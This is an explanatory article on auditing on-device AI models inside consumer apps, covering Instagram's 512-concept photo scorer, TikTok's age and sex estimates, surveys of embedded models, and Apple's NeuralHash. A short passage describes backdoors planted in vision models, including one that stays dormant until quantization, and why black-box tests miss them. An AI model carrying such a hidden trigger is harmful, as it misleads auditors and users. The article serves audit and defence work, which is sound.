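# Auditing on-device AI models shipped inside consumer apps

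## What is an on-device model, and what could it hide?

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the user's own phone or computer instead of a company's server. Phones, browsers and many apps now include these models to read text in photographs, cut people out of their backgrounds, take dictation and suggest replies. Auditing one means checking it for hidden behavior, usually without help from the company that ships it. Hidden behavior is anything the model does, or the app does with it, that nobody told users or reviewers about, whether or not it was intended.

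When a user of Instagram on Android picks a photo from the phone's storage to turn into a Reel, the app's short-video format, a vision model inside the app scores the photo for 512 concepts, among them "beard", "jewelry" and "nudity". The app keeps the ten highest scores. In *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) traced this process on their own phone but could not establish what the ten scores were for. According to *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, their article for general readers in Communications of the ACM, the scoring happens when the user selects the photo, even if they never post it.

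Local models can keep data on the phone, respond faster, and work without a connection. But the researchers argue that local processing also removed a protection. When models ran only on servers, an app had to send a photo off before a model could analyze it, so keeping the photo on the phone also kept it from the model. A local model can examine every camera frame as it arrives, and the app can then send out a description of the photo while truthfully promising that the photo itself never left the phone.

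In *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) showed 21 people the models in Instagram and TikTok. They found that the participants had not known what the models output or when they ran. Of the eleven who spoke about local processing, five said it would change their attitude to the models and six said it would not. The researchers also read both companies' privacy policies and could not confidently match either model to anything in them.

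### One photo, four layers

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) surveys attacks and defenses for on-device AI on phones. It divides an on-device AI system into four layers: input handling, the model file, the runtime and the hardware.

Input handling is ordinary app code. In Instagram's case, it shrinks the chosen photo to 224 by 224 pixels and turns each pixel into three color values, for a total of 150,528 numbers. The model receives only these numbers, unless the app's code also passes in other data such as the caption, account name or location. The input code therefore determines which pictures reach the model and when. It can also change the model's results by itself. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment on real Android apps in which researchers interfered only with input preparation, and the model's performance changed even though the model file had not.

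The model file holds the trained part. Most of it is weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Inference, one run of the model on one input, is a long chain of arithmetic with those numbers. A single unit in a neural network takes the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that reach it and computes

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b),$$

where $b$ and the $w$'s are weights and $f$ is some simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The results become inputs to the next row of units, and so on to the last row, which in Instagram's model gives 512 scores between 0 and 1.

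A reviewer can't read a model file the way they would read a program. Suppose a developer wanted an app to flag photos of children. In program code, some line would have to test for the condition and some line would have to act on the result, and a patient reviewer could find both, even with the names scrambled. In a model, the sensitivity to children is spread across a great many weights, most of which also help recognize things like dogs and sunglasses, so no single weight represents "child".

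An auditor can read some of the file's contents, including the sequence of operations, the size of the input and output, and often a list of labels. These may show, for example, that a model takes a small image and returns 512 named scores. But the operations would be the same multiplications and additions even if the model had been trained very differently, and a label is only a name that a developer chose. When West and colleagues found a TikTok output named "boy_prob", they could only hypothesize that it meant the probability that a face was male.

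Model files for phones often go through one more step, quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits and runs on a small device. For example, with a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.7231 is stored as the whole number 72, which fits in eight bits, and the runtime reads it back as 0.72. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model with roughly eight billion weights takes up 7.5 gigabytes in eight-bit form. Sixteen-bit storage would take twice that, nearly all the memory of a 16-gigabyte phone.

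Apple reports that it compressed its current models substantially while keeping accuracy high. But the rounding makes the file on the phone slightly different from the one that came out of training, so a test of one may not hold for the other. Huang and colleagues describe research in which a backdoor (planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger) was dormant and undetectable in the full-precision model but became active in the quantized one.

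The runtime is the software that loads the file and does the arithmetic. It sets aside memory, feeds in the prepared image and divides the work among the main processor, the graphics chip and, if the device has one, a neural processing unit (NPU), which is built for this kind of calculation. Instagram uses PyTorch, a public library whose calls an outsider can recognize. TikTok's vision model runs on a library that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, built for itself, and West and colleagues judged that earlier detection methods would have missed it.

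At the hardware layer, an auditor needs to know which other software on the device can read the model. TrustZone, the usual isolation technology on phones, divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world, whose memory the normal world cannot read. The secure world is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the processor. A model inside it would be inaccessible to thieves and most auditors.

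So far, slow speed has been a reason not to put large models in the secure world. Wu and colleagues explain that existing phones assign the NPU to the normal world, so a language model in the secure world must run on the main processor. On their test board, an eight-billion-parameter model in the secure world spent 30 seconds computing before it produced its first word, compared with about two seconds in the normal world with the NPU. Their own system removes much of that delay, so speed may not remain an obstacle.

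Instagram's model ran in the normal world with the rest of the app, and the researchers could capture its scores on a phone they controlled. The model returned the scores to the app's code, which sorted them and kept ten. The researchers could not trace those ten any further.

### How the model got onto the phone

A developer can bundle a model inside the app. ML Kit, Google's set of ready-made models for app developers, offers its face detector this way. The model works as soon as the app is installed and, according to Google's documentation, changes only when the developer ships a new version of the app. Anyone with a copy of the app also has the model, so this arrangement is the easiest to audit.

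An app can also download its model after installation. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) documents Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game that Oliveira built. The game writes its hints with one of two language models: Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.6-gigabyte file for phones with at least eight gigabytes of memory, or Qwen3 0.6B, a 614-megabyte file for phones with as little as two. Two people with the same version of the game may therefore be running different models.

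Google's app store has a service, *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, that lets developers send different models to different devices according to phone model, memory or chip. The models can arrive at installation, just afterwards or when the app requests them. Developers update these models together with the app, but *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a large study of Android apps, described models that developers update separately, by having the app download them while it runs. In that case, the copy of the app that a store examined may not contain the model that users end up with.

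A system model is one that the operating system supplies and many apps share. Android's is Gemini Nano, which Google (2026) counted on more than 140 million devices in April. Simon (2026) reported in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple's counterpart comes with macOS 27, where any script can call it. An embedded model is one that an app includes or downloads for its own use.

An app that relies only on a system model contains no weights, just the request it makes and the code that handles the reply. Developers also have less control over a system model. Oliveira decided against Gemini Nano for Palabrita partly because the operating system manages it and an app cannot swap it for another model. Google (2026) suggests that developers with "highly customized or niche use cases" bring their own small language model, so auditors should expect to find both system models and models supplied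 by developers.

An on-device model is not always stored inside the app that uses it. A developer who wants ML Kit's face detector can leave it out of the app and rely on a copy in Google Play Services, a Google component that the apps on a phone share. Google automatically replaces that copy whenever it releases a newer model. An auditor who compared the app's own files before and after the replacement would find no difference.

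### Four kinds of hidden behavior

The simplest thing for an app to hide is how it uses a model. TikTok's camera model looked for faces whenever the camera was open, even with no filter switched on. The model itself need not look odd, because face filters have to find faces too. Hidden processing does not require a model. In 2022, members of the same research group found that Webex, Cisco's video-calling software, was extracting audio measurements from calls while users had their microphones muted. Cisco stopped after they reported it.

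A model can also produce outputs that nobody disclosed. Communications of the ACM lists "crucifix" and "menorah" among the concepts that Instagram's model scores, which someone picking a photo for a Reel has little reason to expect. TikTok does tell users, in the privacy policy quoted by West and colleagues, that it infers such things as age and gender from the information it collects. The policy covers photographs and videos that a user creates or uploads, but a reader may well not take that to include every frame from an open camera.

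A backdoor is behavior that somebody has planted in a model on purpose. The model works normally until a trigger appears, such as a mark on a traffic sign in one example from Huang and colleagues. The developer may have planted the backdoor, but so may someone else, since researchers have added backdoors to finished on-device models without any part in the original training. Ordinary testing offers little protection because a tester who does not know the trigger will see only normal behavior. However, the cases in the survey are research demonstrations, and the survey describes altering a deployed model without leaving observable changes as an unsolved problem for attackers.

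An on-device model can also have failures that nobody planned and that the developer may not know about. TikTok's model estimated the age of babies and toddlers at about 13, the minimum age for an account, and Instagram's gave images of Asian women higher scores for the Great Wall of China. These failures are hidden because users can't know that a model works worse for people like them. The harm depends on how the app uses the results. A wrong age is trivial if the app only uses it to adjust a filter, but serious if the app uses it to decide who may open an account. The researchers could not determine what either company did with the results. An auditor also could not tell from the weights alone whether a model that fails on one rare pattern was sabotaged or just badly trained.

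### What an audit has to answer

An audit of any of these has to establish whether a model is present, what it computes, whether it is the version that somebody checked, and where its outputs go.

Finding out whether an app uses an on-device model requires checking both the app and the device. Searching the app's files without running them (static analysis) helps, but it can turn up code that goes unused and miss models that the app does use. TikTok's app contained code for detecting beauty and facial expressions that never ran during the researchers' study. An app that calls a model built into the operating system has no model file to find.

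To find out what the model computes, an auditor can feed it chosen inputs and record the outputs, which is a black-box test, or try to infer something from its weights. Black-box tests detect some hidden behavior much better than others. They will reveal worse accuracy for one group given enough well-chosen photographs of that group, but they may miss a backdoor, however many photographs are used, if none contains its trigger. Even a good result holds only for the model together with the input handling the auditor used, because preparing the photos differently can change the scores.

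The version question also concerns the model, but only whether the file is bit-for-bit identical to the one the auditor examined. The app and the delivery route determine how long the answer stays valid. After publishing their results, the researchers went back to Instagram and found a new model with more than 1,500 concepts. Their tests of the 512-concept model had established nothing about it. If developers send different variants to different phones, an auditor with one phone may never receive the file that most users have.

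The app alone determines where a model's outputs go. An image model like Instagram's returns numbers to the code that called it and cannot store or send them itself. Google's store enforces this separation for the models it delivers by requiring that a model package contain only models, with any code to run them elsewhere in the app. The app could use the same 512 scores to suggest a caption and then discard them, or add them to an advertising profile, and the model's weights would be identical in both cases. An auditor therefore has to follow the app while it runs, which is called dynamic analysis. In TikTok's case, this led the researchers to an encrypted file on the phone where the app had written its estimates of age and gender. They found no evidence that the estimates left the device, and they did not find out what the file was for.

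## How many models inside apps can researchers find and read?

Since 2018, several research groups have downloaded apps in bulk and searched them for embedded models. Their surveys are the best evidence of how much an outsider can learn with only a copy of an app. Their counts differ widely, mainly because the groups chose different apps and defined "using AI" differently.

### The surveys so far

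In *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined the 500 most-downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, as of September 2018. They searched the apps for frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to run neural networks, and concluded that 211 apps ran such networks on the phone. Those apps were 1.3% of the sample but had 11.9% of its downloads. The researchers extracted 176 models from 71 of the apps and could analyze 98 of them, from 42 apps. For the other 169 of the 211 apps, or four in five, they had good evidence of a neural network but no model they could read.

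*Mind Your Weight(s)* searched apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores for model files as well as frameworks. It found 1,468 apps with on-device models, 602 of which left their models completely unprotected. Of the 6,522 model files, 4,254 were unprotected. Developers encrypted models in about a quarter of the relevant apps on Google Play and about two-thirds of those on 360 Mobile Assistant, one of the Chinese stores.

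The same researchers ran 82 of the apps that seemed to encrypt their models, to see whether the encryption protected them. They could start the AI feature in only 29, partly because many of the Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered a readable model from 18 of those 29.

By April 2021, models on Google Play had become easier to read. *Smart at what cost?* (Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2021) found AI libraries in 377 popular apps and 1,666 readable models in 342 of those apps. Standardization probably helped, since 1,436 of the models were in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones, which public software can open.

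An auditor can sometimes run a model without being able to read it. In *DeMistify*, a 2024 study, Ren, Zuo and colleagues started with 427,471 free apps that were on Google Play in September 2021. They narrowed these to 1,511 apps whose AI features one person had checked by hand, spending at least seven minutes on each. Of the 15,435 models in these apps, 61% were in plain form, 37% were in private formats that common software cannot open, and 2% were encrypted.

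Even so, the researchers got the models in 1,250 of the 1,511 apps to process inputs that they supplied. They succeeded more often with apps that used private formats (940 of 1,025) than with apps that used plain files (274 of 401), and least often with apps that used encryption (38 of 85). These results are encouraging for black-box testing, since a private format may hide a model's weights without preventing anyone from testing it.

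In the largest survey, *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, Li, Dang and colleagues searched more than seven million apps in AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps, and labeled 56,682 of them AI apps. They also used the broadest definition of an AI app. Nearly a quarter of the apps they labeled used AI services in the cloud, so the total is not a count of apps with embedded models.

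*A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was the first survey of models in iPhone apps. The researchers found 1,883 models in 334 of 2,907 apps, but they had picked about 600 of those apps because they expected to find models in them. Of the 2,312 top free apps, which they chose without regard to AI, 190 had models. The most common format was Apple's Core ML. The researchers could see the structure of a Core ML model but found its weights hard to extract.

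| Survey | Sample | What counted | Apps counted | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,500 top free apps, Google Play, 2018 | Software for running neural networks on the phone | 211 | 1.3% |
| *Mind Your Weight(s)* | 46,753 apps, one US and two Chinese stores | AI software and a model file | 1,468 | 3.1% |
| Almeida and colleagues | 16,653 top free apps, Google Play, 2021 | AI software | 377 | 2.3% |
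| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 free apps, Google Play, 2021 | An on-device AI feature, confirmed by hand | 1,511 | 0.4% |
| Li and colleagues | 7,259,232 apps, research archive | AI keywords, including cloud services | 56,682 | 0.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,312 top free iPhone apps, 2022 | A model file that loads and runs | 190 | 8.2% |

The figures in the last column don't show a trend because they come from different kinds of samples. Popular apps adopted on-device models first, so a sample that includes many lower-ranked apps will have a lower share. The iPhone figure comes from a small group of leading apps in a later year, so it doesn't show that iPhone developers use more models than Android developers.

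These findings are out of date, since the newest apps in any of the studies are from 2023. Those apps appear in *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025). *LLMAID* covers apps whose store descriptions already suggested AI, and it includes cloud services, so it can't supply a current rate for embedded models either.

The models have changed a great deal since then. Xu and colleagues reported a median model size of 1.6 megabytes in 2018, and the iPhone models averaged less than half a megabyte. The smaller of the two language models in Palabrita, a word game from 2026, is nearly 400 times the size of that 2018 median. According to Oliveira, phones can now run models with hundreds of millions to billions of parameters, and developers can choose from a growing public catalog of models packaged for phones. The old surveys still offer useful information about searching for models, but their percentages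 are probably a poor guide to the apps people install today.

### Why a search misses models

Most of the surveys depended on lists of telltale names, such as those of known frameworks and file types, which miss anything their compilers hadn't heard of. *Mind Your Weight(s)* tested its detector on 219 apps known to use machine learning and missed 30, all built on less popular frameworks. Li and colleagues, who left ambiguous terms off their list to avoid false alarms, missed 37 of 225 known AI apps.

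Ren and colleagues found that the earlier detector had raised a false alarm by matching "rnn", the abbreviation for recurrent neural network, inside the ordinary programming name "PatternNode".

Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed list with a language model that infers the purpose of each app component from its name. On 3,819 Android apps, this method identified more than twice as many AI apps as the keyword tool from Li's group. Some of the difference must come from apps that use cloud services, but it still strongly suggests that keyword surveys undercounted.

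An encrypted model file looks like random data until the app decrypts it, so a researcher may know that a model is there but learn nothing else about it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* found that about 35% of model files were encrypted, while Ren and colleagues found 2% and Li and colleagues found 0.25%. The Chinese stores account for part of the gap, since many apps there used commercial face-recognition software that came with encrypted models. The low figures may also be too low, because a search tool may not recognize an encrypted model if its file has a meaningless name, and would then leave it out of both the total and the encrypted share.

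Weights in a private format may be unencrypted, but public software isn't built to read the developer's layout. Private runtimes, like the one ByteDance built for TikTok, make models harder to recognize for a similar reason. In 2018, 34 of the 211 apps that Xu and colleagues identified used none of the frameworks on their list.

A developer can also ship a model without a separate model file. Some frameworks can convert a model into program code, which the developer then compiles with the rest of the app. The weights are still in the app, mixed in with the rest of the compiled code, but a search for model files won't find them.

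Finally, an app may download its model only after it is installed. *Mind Your Weight(s)* found 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no models, and inferred that these apps must do this. The researchers considered it impractical to install and run tens of thousands of apps to check. About a year later, Almeida and colleagues searched the supplementary files that Google Play delivers alongside apps and found no models there. They also downloaded the apps again while posing as a phone three generations older, and saw no sign that developers tailored models to devices.

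That reassuring result probably no longer holds. Google Play now has a service for this kind of tailoring, and today's language models are too big for the packages that the surveys opened. In 2021 an Android app's main package was limited to 100 megabytes, and both of Palabrita's models are far larger. A search for model files will also find nothing in apps that rely on a system model.

### The same models in many apps

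The number of model files overstates the number of different models. Only 318 of the 1,666 models that Almeida and colleagues extracted were unique. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, examined 267 TensorFlow Lite models from 101 Android apps and found that 182 were identical models from Mobile Vision, a Google toolkit.

Many of the remaining 85 models also had public ancestors. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often take a finished one and retrain it on their own examples, sometimes changing only the last few layers. This is called fine-tuning. To look for it, the researchers treated each model as a list of layers and found the longest series of matching layers that two lists had in common, in the same order. They then calculated

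$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2L_{\text{match}}}{L_{\text{total}}},$$

where $L_{\text{match}}$ is the number of matching layers and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the number of layers in the two models combined. If two models have 30 layers each and 27 of them match, the similarity is 54/60, or 0.9. By this measure, 52 of the 85 models were more than 80% similar to a model in TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection. The structure could be a coincidence of two developers following the same well-known design, but 43 of the 85 also had a large share of their weights in common with a public model, which is much harder to explain that way.

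Searching for exact copies gives a far smaller number. Li and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of the models in their apps with those of 90 public models and found only 175 apps that used an unchanged public model under a new name. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, so this method can't detect fine-tuning.

Encrypted models often appear in multiple apps too. *Mind Your Weight(s)* found that only 22% of the protected models were unique to one app, and that the most widely shared was in 81. The 18 models that the researchers recovered were used, with the same protection, in 347 apps. Some of the sharing may not be legitimate. In 60 cases, different companies were using the same license, and one license was used by 12 companies.

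Because apps reuse models, auditors may learn about many apps by examining one model. But fine-tuning can change what a model recognizes while leaving most of its layers unchanged, so finding no problems in a public model doesn't rule out problems in the models derived from it. An app may also use different models on different kinds of phone. Hu and colleagues compared their 334 iPhone apps with the Android versions and found that only 22 had exactly the same set of models on both. TikTok's age-prediction model did appear on both platforms.

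Researchers can seldom get around Apple's format by reading an Android copy of the same model. Of the 1,883 iPhone models, 332 had an identical counterpart on Android, and only 62 of those pairs involved a Core ML model on the iPhone and a more readable version on Android.

### Protection keeps auditors out too

The surveys of model protection mostly treat a readable model as a security failure. That is reasonable from the developer's side, because a competitor who copies the file avoids the cost of licensing or developing a model. *Mind Your Weight(s)* reports that Face++, a Chinese supplier of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a license that works offline. It also estimates that developing a model in-house costs about $772,000, nearly all of it a year's pay for five engineers.

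Theft can also harm users. In the same survey, 872 of the 1,468 apps used models for liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a living person rather than something like a photograph. More than 100 apps used on-device models in banking and loan services. A criminal who has a private copy of an identity-check model can practice fooling it as often as they like without the bank noticing.

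Hiding a model's weights may not prevent attackers from fooling it. Hu and colleagues tested ten Core ML models whose weights they could not read and fooled all of them, with an average success rate of 75%. Hiding a model may protect the developer's investment better than it protects the people who rely on the model.

Some forms of protection hinder auditors more than thieves. The simplest form of obfuscation removes the meaningful names from a model file. A thief can still run the model and sell the result, but an auditor loses what is often the best clue to the model's purpose. Without the name "boy_prob", West and colleagues would have had another unexplained number from TikTok's model.

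Encryption also hinders an auditor studying a whole app store more than someone after a single model. The phone has to decrypt a model to run it, so a determined person with one valuable target has a fair chance of getting it, but the auditor has to succeed hundreds of times. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, the researchers could not get far enough with 53 of 82 apps to test whether the encryption worked.

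A trusted execution environment would be a much stronger barrier to both. In 2020 it looked impractical for most apps, because 797 of the 1,468 used the phone's graphics chip to speed up their models, and the secure part of the processor couldn't easily use that chip. But when the researchers warned 12 companies that their models were exposed, five replied, and one of them was waiting for hardware that could encrypt its models securely. The faster system that Wu and colleagues built suggests the wait may not be much longer. If such systems reach ordinary phones, outsiders could still give an app inputs and watch what it does, but they would generally need the developer's help to read the weights.

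As a possible compromise, the developer could agree to give an auditor either a readable copy of the model under a confidentiality contract or a test version that accepts the auditor's inputs and returns the raw outputs. The test version reveals less. It would be enough for measuring, for example, whether age estimates are less accurate for some groups than others, but not for searching the weights for a backdoor. Either way, the auditor would also need a way to confirm that the model they tested is the one on users' phones.

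An agreement with a model's supplier could be more useful to an auditor than asking the app's developer. Many developers buy a finished package from a supplier such as SenseTime and, like the auditor, see only its inputs and outputs. Eleven of the 18 models in *Mind Your Weight(s)* came from SenseTime's software, and they affected 186 apps.

More modestly, developers could publish each model's purpose and list of outputs while keeping the weights secret. This would only slightly weaken their protection against copying. Instagram's users would have learned about the 512 concepts from such a list, although an auditor would still have to check that it was complete.

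### What a count cannot tell

Even if a researcher could overcome all of these obstacles and list every model in every app, the list would soon be out of date. Li and colleagues found that the models had changed in 2,225 of the 4,818 updated AI apps they examined.

It would also show little about what the models do. Hu and colleagues tried to work this out for 420 models from 68 iPhone apps. They compared each model's structure with well-known designs, looked at the form of its output, and read file names, labels and the app's own description. Then they ran the app to check their guess. If a file's name suggested face detection, they tried the features that used the camera or photos until they found one that detected faces. If they couldn't find one, they used the broader label "object detection". They assigned a use to all but 15 of the models.

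This is a sensible way to survey what developers build, but it works poorly for finding hidden behavior. The researchers confirmed a model's purpose by finding a visible feature that matched it. If an app used a model for something undisclosed, the model would get either a vague label or, worse, the label of an innocent feature that also used it. TikTok's face detector would easily be matched to the app's face filters. Instagram's model would most likely be labeled "image classification", which is accurate but omits what West and colleagues found interesting about it.

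## What have tests of models in shipped products revealed?

To find out what a model does inside an app, researchers have to watch it run on inputs whose correct answers they already know. West and colleagues did this with the vision models in TikTok and Instagram. Independent developers had done something similar in 2021 with NeuralHash, a model Apple put on iPhones to recognize copies of known images.

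### How the researchers watched TikTok and Instagram

When the work began in September 2022, the researchers expected both apps to use well-known AI libraries. According to Communications of the ACM, they searched the apps' code for calls to those libraries and found none. Published techniques for reaching on-device models didn't help either, so they developed their own three-stage method.

The researchers first had to detect when an app was running a model. An app runs tens of thousands of functions, or small program steps, every second, and recording them all would overload the phone. The researchers built a version of Android that recorded only certain kinds of function, used the apps normally, and searched the records. Developers had scrambled many of the functions' names, but the values passing through them were easier to recognize. For example, a model that classifies pictures often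 returns numbers between 0 and 1, sometimes with readable labels. TikTok's records contained messages giving a count of faces, the position of a face, an age and the "boy_prob" value.

They then traced the data back to the model's input and forward to wherever the scores went. Tracing the input matters because an age estimate could depend on more than a face. If an app also considered which videos someone watched, a test that used only photographs would misrepresent its accuracy.

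In the last stage, the researchers gave each model labeled test images and recorded its scores. They did this inside the running app, without copying the weights, partly for legal reasons and partly to keep the test close to normal use. "We were basically watching the apps in action," Kassem Fawaz, who led the project, says in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Popular social media mobile apps extract data from photos on your phone*. The test was black-box, but the researchers could see raw scores that the apps never show their users.

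### TikTok's estimates of age and sex

TikTok's model ran whenever the camera was active, so the researchers only had to put faces in front of it. They set up a phone facing a screen in a dark room and displayed photographs from FairFace, a public collection of 108,501 images labeled with age range, sex and ethnicity. The experiment took two weeks. West and colleagues analyzed 44,903 images in which TikTok had detected exactly one face, so the results can't be used to tell whether the model overlooks some groups more often than others.

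The median predicted age for children aged 0 to 2 was 13. If TikTok had used the model to enforce its minimum age of 13, about half of the babies and toddlers in the test would have passed. The median predictions for older children, who are more likely to open accounts, were also too high. The model was more accurate for Asian children than for other children. The differences between ethnic groups shrank with age, and the researchers found no statistically reliable differences among people over 60.

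Using photographs on a screen instead of live faces may have caused some of the errors. But that setup doesn't easily explain why the model did worse with children than with adults, since the researchers showed it photographs of both groups in the same way.

The model also gave each face a score for sex, with values near 0 meaning female and near 1 meaning male. The scores were uncertain for young children, whose sex is hard to tell from a face anyway. They were more certain for older people, especially men, but became uncertain again for people over 70. Among the seven ethnic groups in FairFace, the scores were least certain for Black people, both men and women.

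West and colleagues showed that this model would be a poor age check, but they did not show that TikTok used it to check ages. The model examined live camera frames on the phone. TikTok's chief executive had spoken publicly about a different method, comparing the age users give with the videos they post, which the company could analyze on its own servers.

### Instagram's 512 scores

Instagram's model ran when a user chose a photo for a Reel or recorded one with the camera. The researchers passed their test images directly to the model within the app.

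They first checked whether the concept names were accurate. For 87 of the 512 concepts, they found matching categories in ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled pictures. The model generally gave higher scores to pictures that contained the object than to pictures that didn't, so those names seem accurate. For most of the other 425 concepts, outsiders still have little evidence beyond the name of what the model is detecting.

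Testing the scores for facial features was harder because no public collection had enough faces labeled by both demographic group and details such as braids or jewelry. The researchers instead made pictures with an image generator, covering ten concepts and eight groups (men and women who appeared Asian, Black, Indian or White). This gave them 28,919 pairs, each matching a picture with one concept to look for in it. The same picture could appear in more than one pair, for example with both "blond" and "blonde". People checked about 89% of the pairs by hand, and the main results use only those.

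The researchers measured accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. For the concept "eyeglasses", it is the chance that a randomly chosen face with glasses gets a higher score than a randomly chosen face without them. If $s_+$ is the score of the face with glasses and $s_-$ the score of the face without, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-).$$

Suppose a model scores three faces with glasses at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two without glasses at 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a face that has glasses with one that doesn't. The model puts five pairs in the right order and gets one wrong, because 0.3 is lower than 0.5. Its AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 83 on the 0-to-100 scale that West and colleagues used. A perfect model would score 100, and random guessing would average 50.

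These were Instagram's results for "eyeglasses":

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80.09 | 78.02 |
| Black | 85.76 | 89.44 |
| Indian | 86.13 | 91.32 |
| White | 94.23 | 91.98 |

When one person wore glasses and the other didn't, the model put them in the wrong order about 6% of the time for two White men and about 22% of the time for two Asian women.

That gap in AUC means the model works less well for some groups, but it doesn't measure how often Instagram would keep a wrong label. AUC compares the scores that different photos get for one concept, while Instagram compares all 512 concept scores for a single photo and keeps the top ten. A model could rank faces badly for "eyeglasses" and still put the concept in the top ten for the right photos, or the reverse.

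Some of the other rows are hard to trust. For "hair", the AUC ranged from about 35 to 57, roughly what guessing would achieve, perhaps because few of the faces were useful examples of having no hair. For "braiding", it was 15 among Indian women, so the model usually gave the higher score to the woman without braids. An odd set of generated pictures seems a more likely cause than a model that recognizes braids backwards. No one group had the lowest AUC in every row. White men had the highest for glasses and the lowest for "blonde".

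The researchers tested age separately, using 42,130 FairFace photographs. Scores for "child" were correctly higher for people under 20 than for older people, but scores for "baby" varied widely among the youngest children. Overall, Instagram was much better than TikTok at classifying images by age, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

They also looked for concepts that the model associated with a group for no good reason. They replaced the background of each generated face with plain gray so that scenery could not affect the scores, then identified the concepts that scored significantly higher for one group than for the others. Besides the Great Wall of China for Asian women, they found "video game" for Black women, "skydiving" for Indian men, "art painting" for White women and "nudity" for White men.

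This is weaker evidence than the accuracy results. The image generator may have given the groups different clothes, poses or lighting, which a gray background doesn't remove. The published list also gives only the names of the concepts, not the sizes of the differences, and in a sample this large even a small difference can be statistically significant. Still, such associations wouldn't be surprising. The conference's reviewers said the biases were roughly consistent with those other studies had found in other vision models.

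### Code that never ran

The reviewers' more serious concern was that the paper didn't establish how the apps used the models, or whether they used them at all, which made it hard to judge how much the errors mattered. West and colleagues treated that question as outside the scope of their study. In the university's account, Jack West describes Instagram accumulating information on the phone, with no evidence that anyone had accessed or sent it. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers had not traced the scores through the rest of the app.

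The researchers also found features that seemed to be switched off. TikTok's face-filter software included code for detecting animals, along with the unused code for beauty and facial expressions. The app also had code for loading other models in place of the one they observed, but when they ran that code, the app received none. In Instagram, they found a database with columns for scores such as "smiling", "food" and "aesthetic". The app added an entry whenever a new picture appeared in the phone's gallery, but every score was zero.

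The companies might have abandoned these features, not launched them yet, or turned them on only in certain countries or on certain phones. The apps might also have turned them off because they detected the researchers.

Both apps seemed to run fewer functions when West and colleagues attached their monitoring software. Many apps check whether someone has modified the phone or is interfering with the program, and respond by closing or disabling some features. West and colleagues describe this as a common way to protect users from tampering, and nothing in their findings suggests that either company meant to mislead auditors. But the researchers couldn't tell which functions had stopped, so they didn't know what they had missed.

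As a result, the study is much better evidence that a feature runs than that it doesn't. The researchers saw TikTok's face model run, but a feature that stayed off during their tests might still work on an ordinary phone. They reduced this problem by using a standard version of Android as well as their own, although they still needed monitoring software to read the scores.

The researchers examined only some of the models that ran. They set aside three that were active while users scrolled through TikTok's feed because these weren't vision models. Instagram had a model for deciding how to crop pictures, but it appeared to pick the center every time.

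### What the companies had told users

According to West and colleagues' summary, Instagram's privacy policy allowed the company to use its camera feature for analytics, personalizing recommendations, providing information to advertisers and partners, and testing new features. Those purposes would cover nearly anything Instagram might do with the 512 scores. But the permission concerned the camera feature, and the model also analyzed photos that users picked from storage.

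TikTok's policy came closer to describing the model's results, since it mentioned inferring age and gender. It also allowed TikTok to use people's information to improve its machine-learning models, and to share information with advertising and analytics companies. A careful reader of either policy might have guessed that some analysis took place, but neither passage said that it could begin before the user posted anything.

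The researchers' accounts include no response from Meta, which owns Instagram, or from TikTok, but Cisco changed Webex after the group's earlier report. The researchers don't say why Instagram later switched to a model with more than 1,500 concepts, and they give no accuracy results for that model.

The same group demonstrated the two original models again in June and July 2024, this time to the 21 people in its interview study. Participants could point TikTok's camera at themselves and watch the estimates change. The demonstrations confirmed that the group could reproduce its basic finding, but they weren't an independent replication and didn't measure accuracy.

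The demonstrations showed that people cared about when a model ran as well as what it produced. Several participants found TikTok's model creepy because it gave no sign that it was running, and one recalled having had the TikTok camera open in the shower. Instagram's model seemed more consensual because the user had to choose a photo first, but the number of concepts made people uneasy. West and colleagues sent every participant a follow-up survey two weeks after the last interview, and eight of the 17 who replied said they had changed their behavior. All the participants came from one university's mailing list, so that proportion is weak evidence about users in general.

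### Apple's NeuralHash

Apple, by contrast, published a description of its model and invited outsiders to check it. In early August 2021, it announced a system to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photos that people were uploading to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple planned to introduce the system with that year's new iPhone software, iOS 15.

NeuralHash is a neural network that turns a picture into a 96-bit number, called a hash. It is meant to give the same number when someone resizes or slightly crops a picture, and a different number for a different picture. An ordinary cryptographic hash, by contrast, changes completely if one pixel changes. The iPhone would compare each photo's hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images, without the result being readable on the phone. Apple's servers could read the results only after an account passed a threshold,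 initially 30 matches. Apple's staff would then review reduced copies of the matching photos before reporting anyone.

In a security review of the plan, Apple (2021) argued that outsiders could verify much of this themselves. The model, the encrypted list and the matching code would all be part of the operating system. Apple would send the same copy to every user and never update those parts separately. An auditor who examined them on one iPhone would therefore have examined them on every iPhone, whereas no one could guarantee the same for Instagram.

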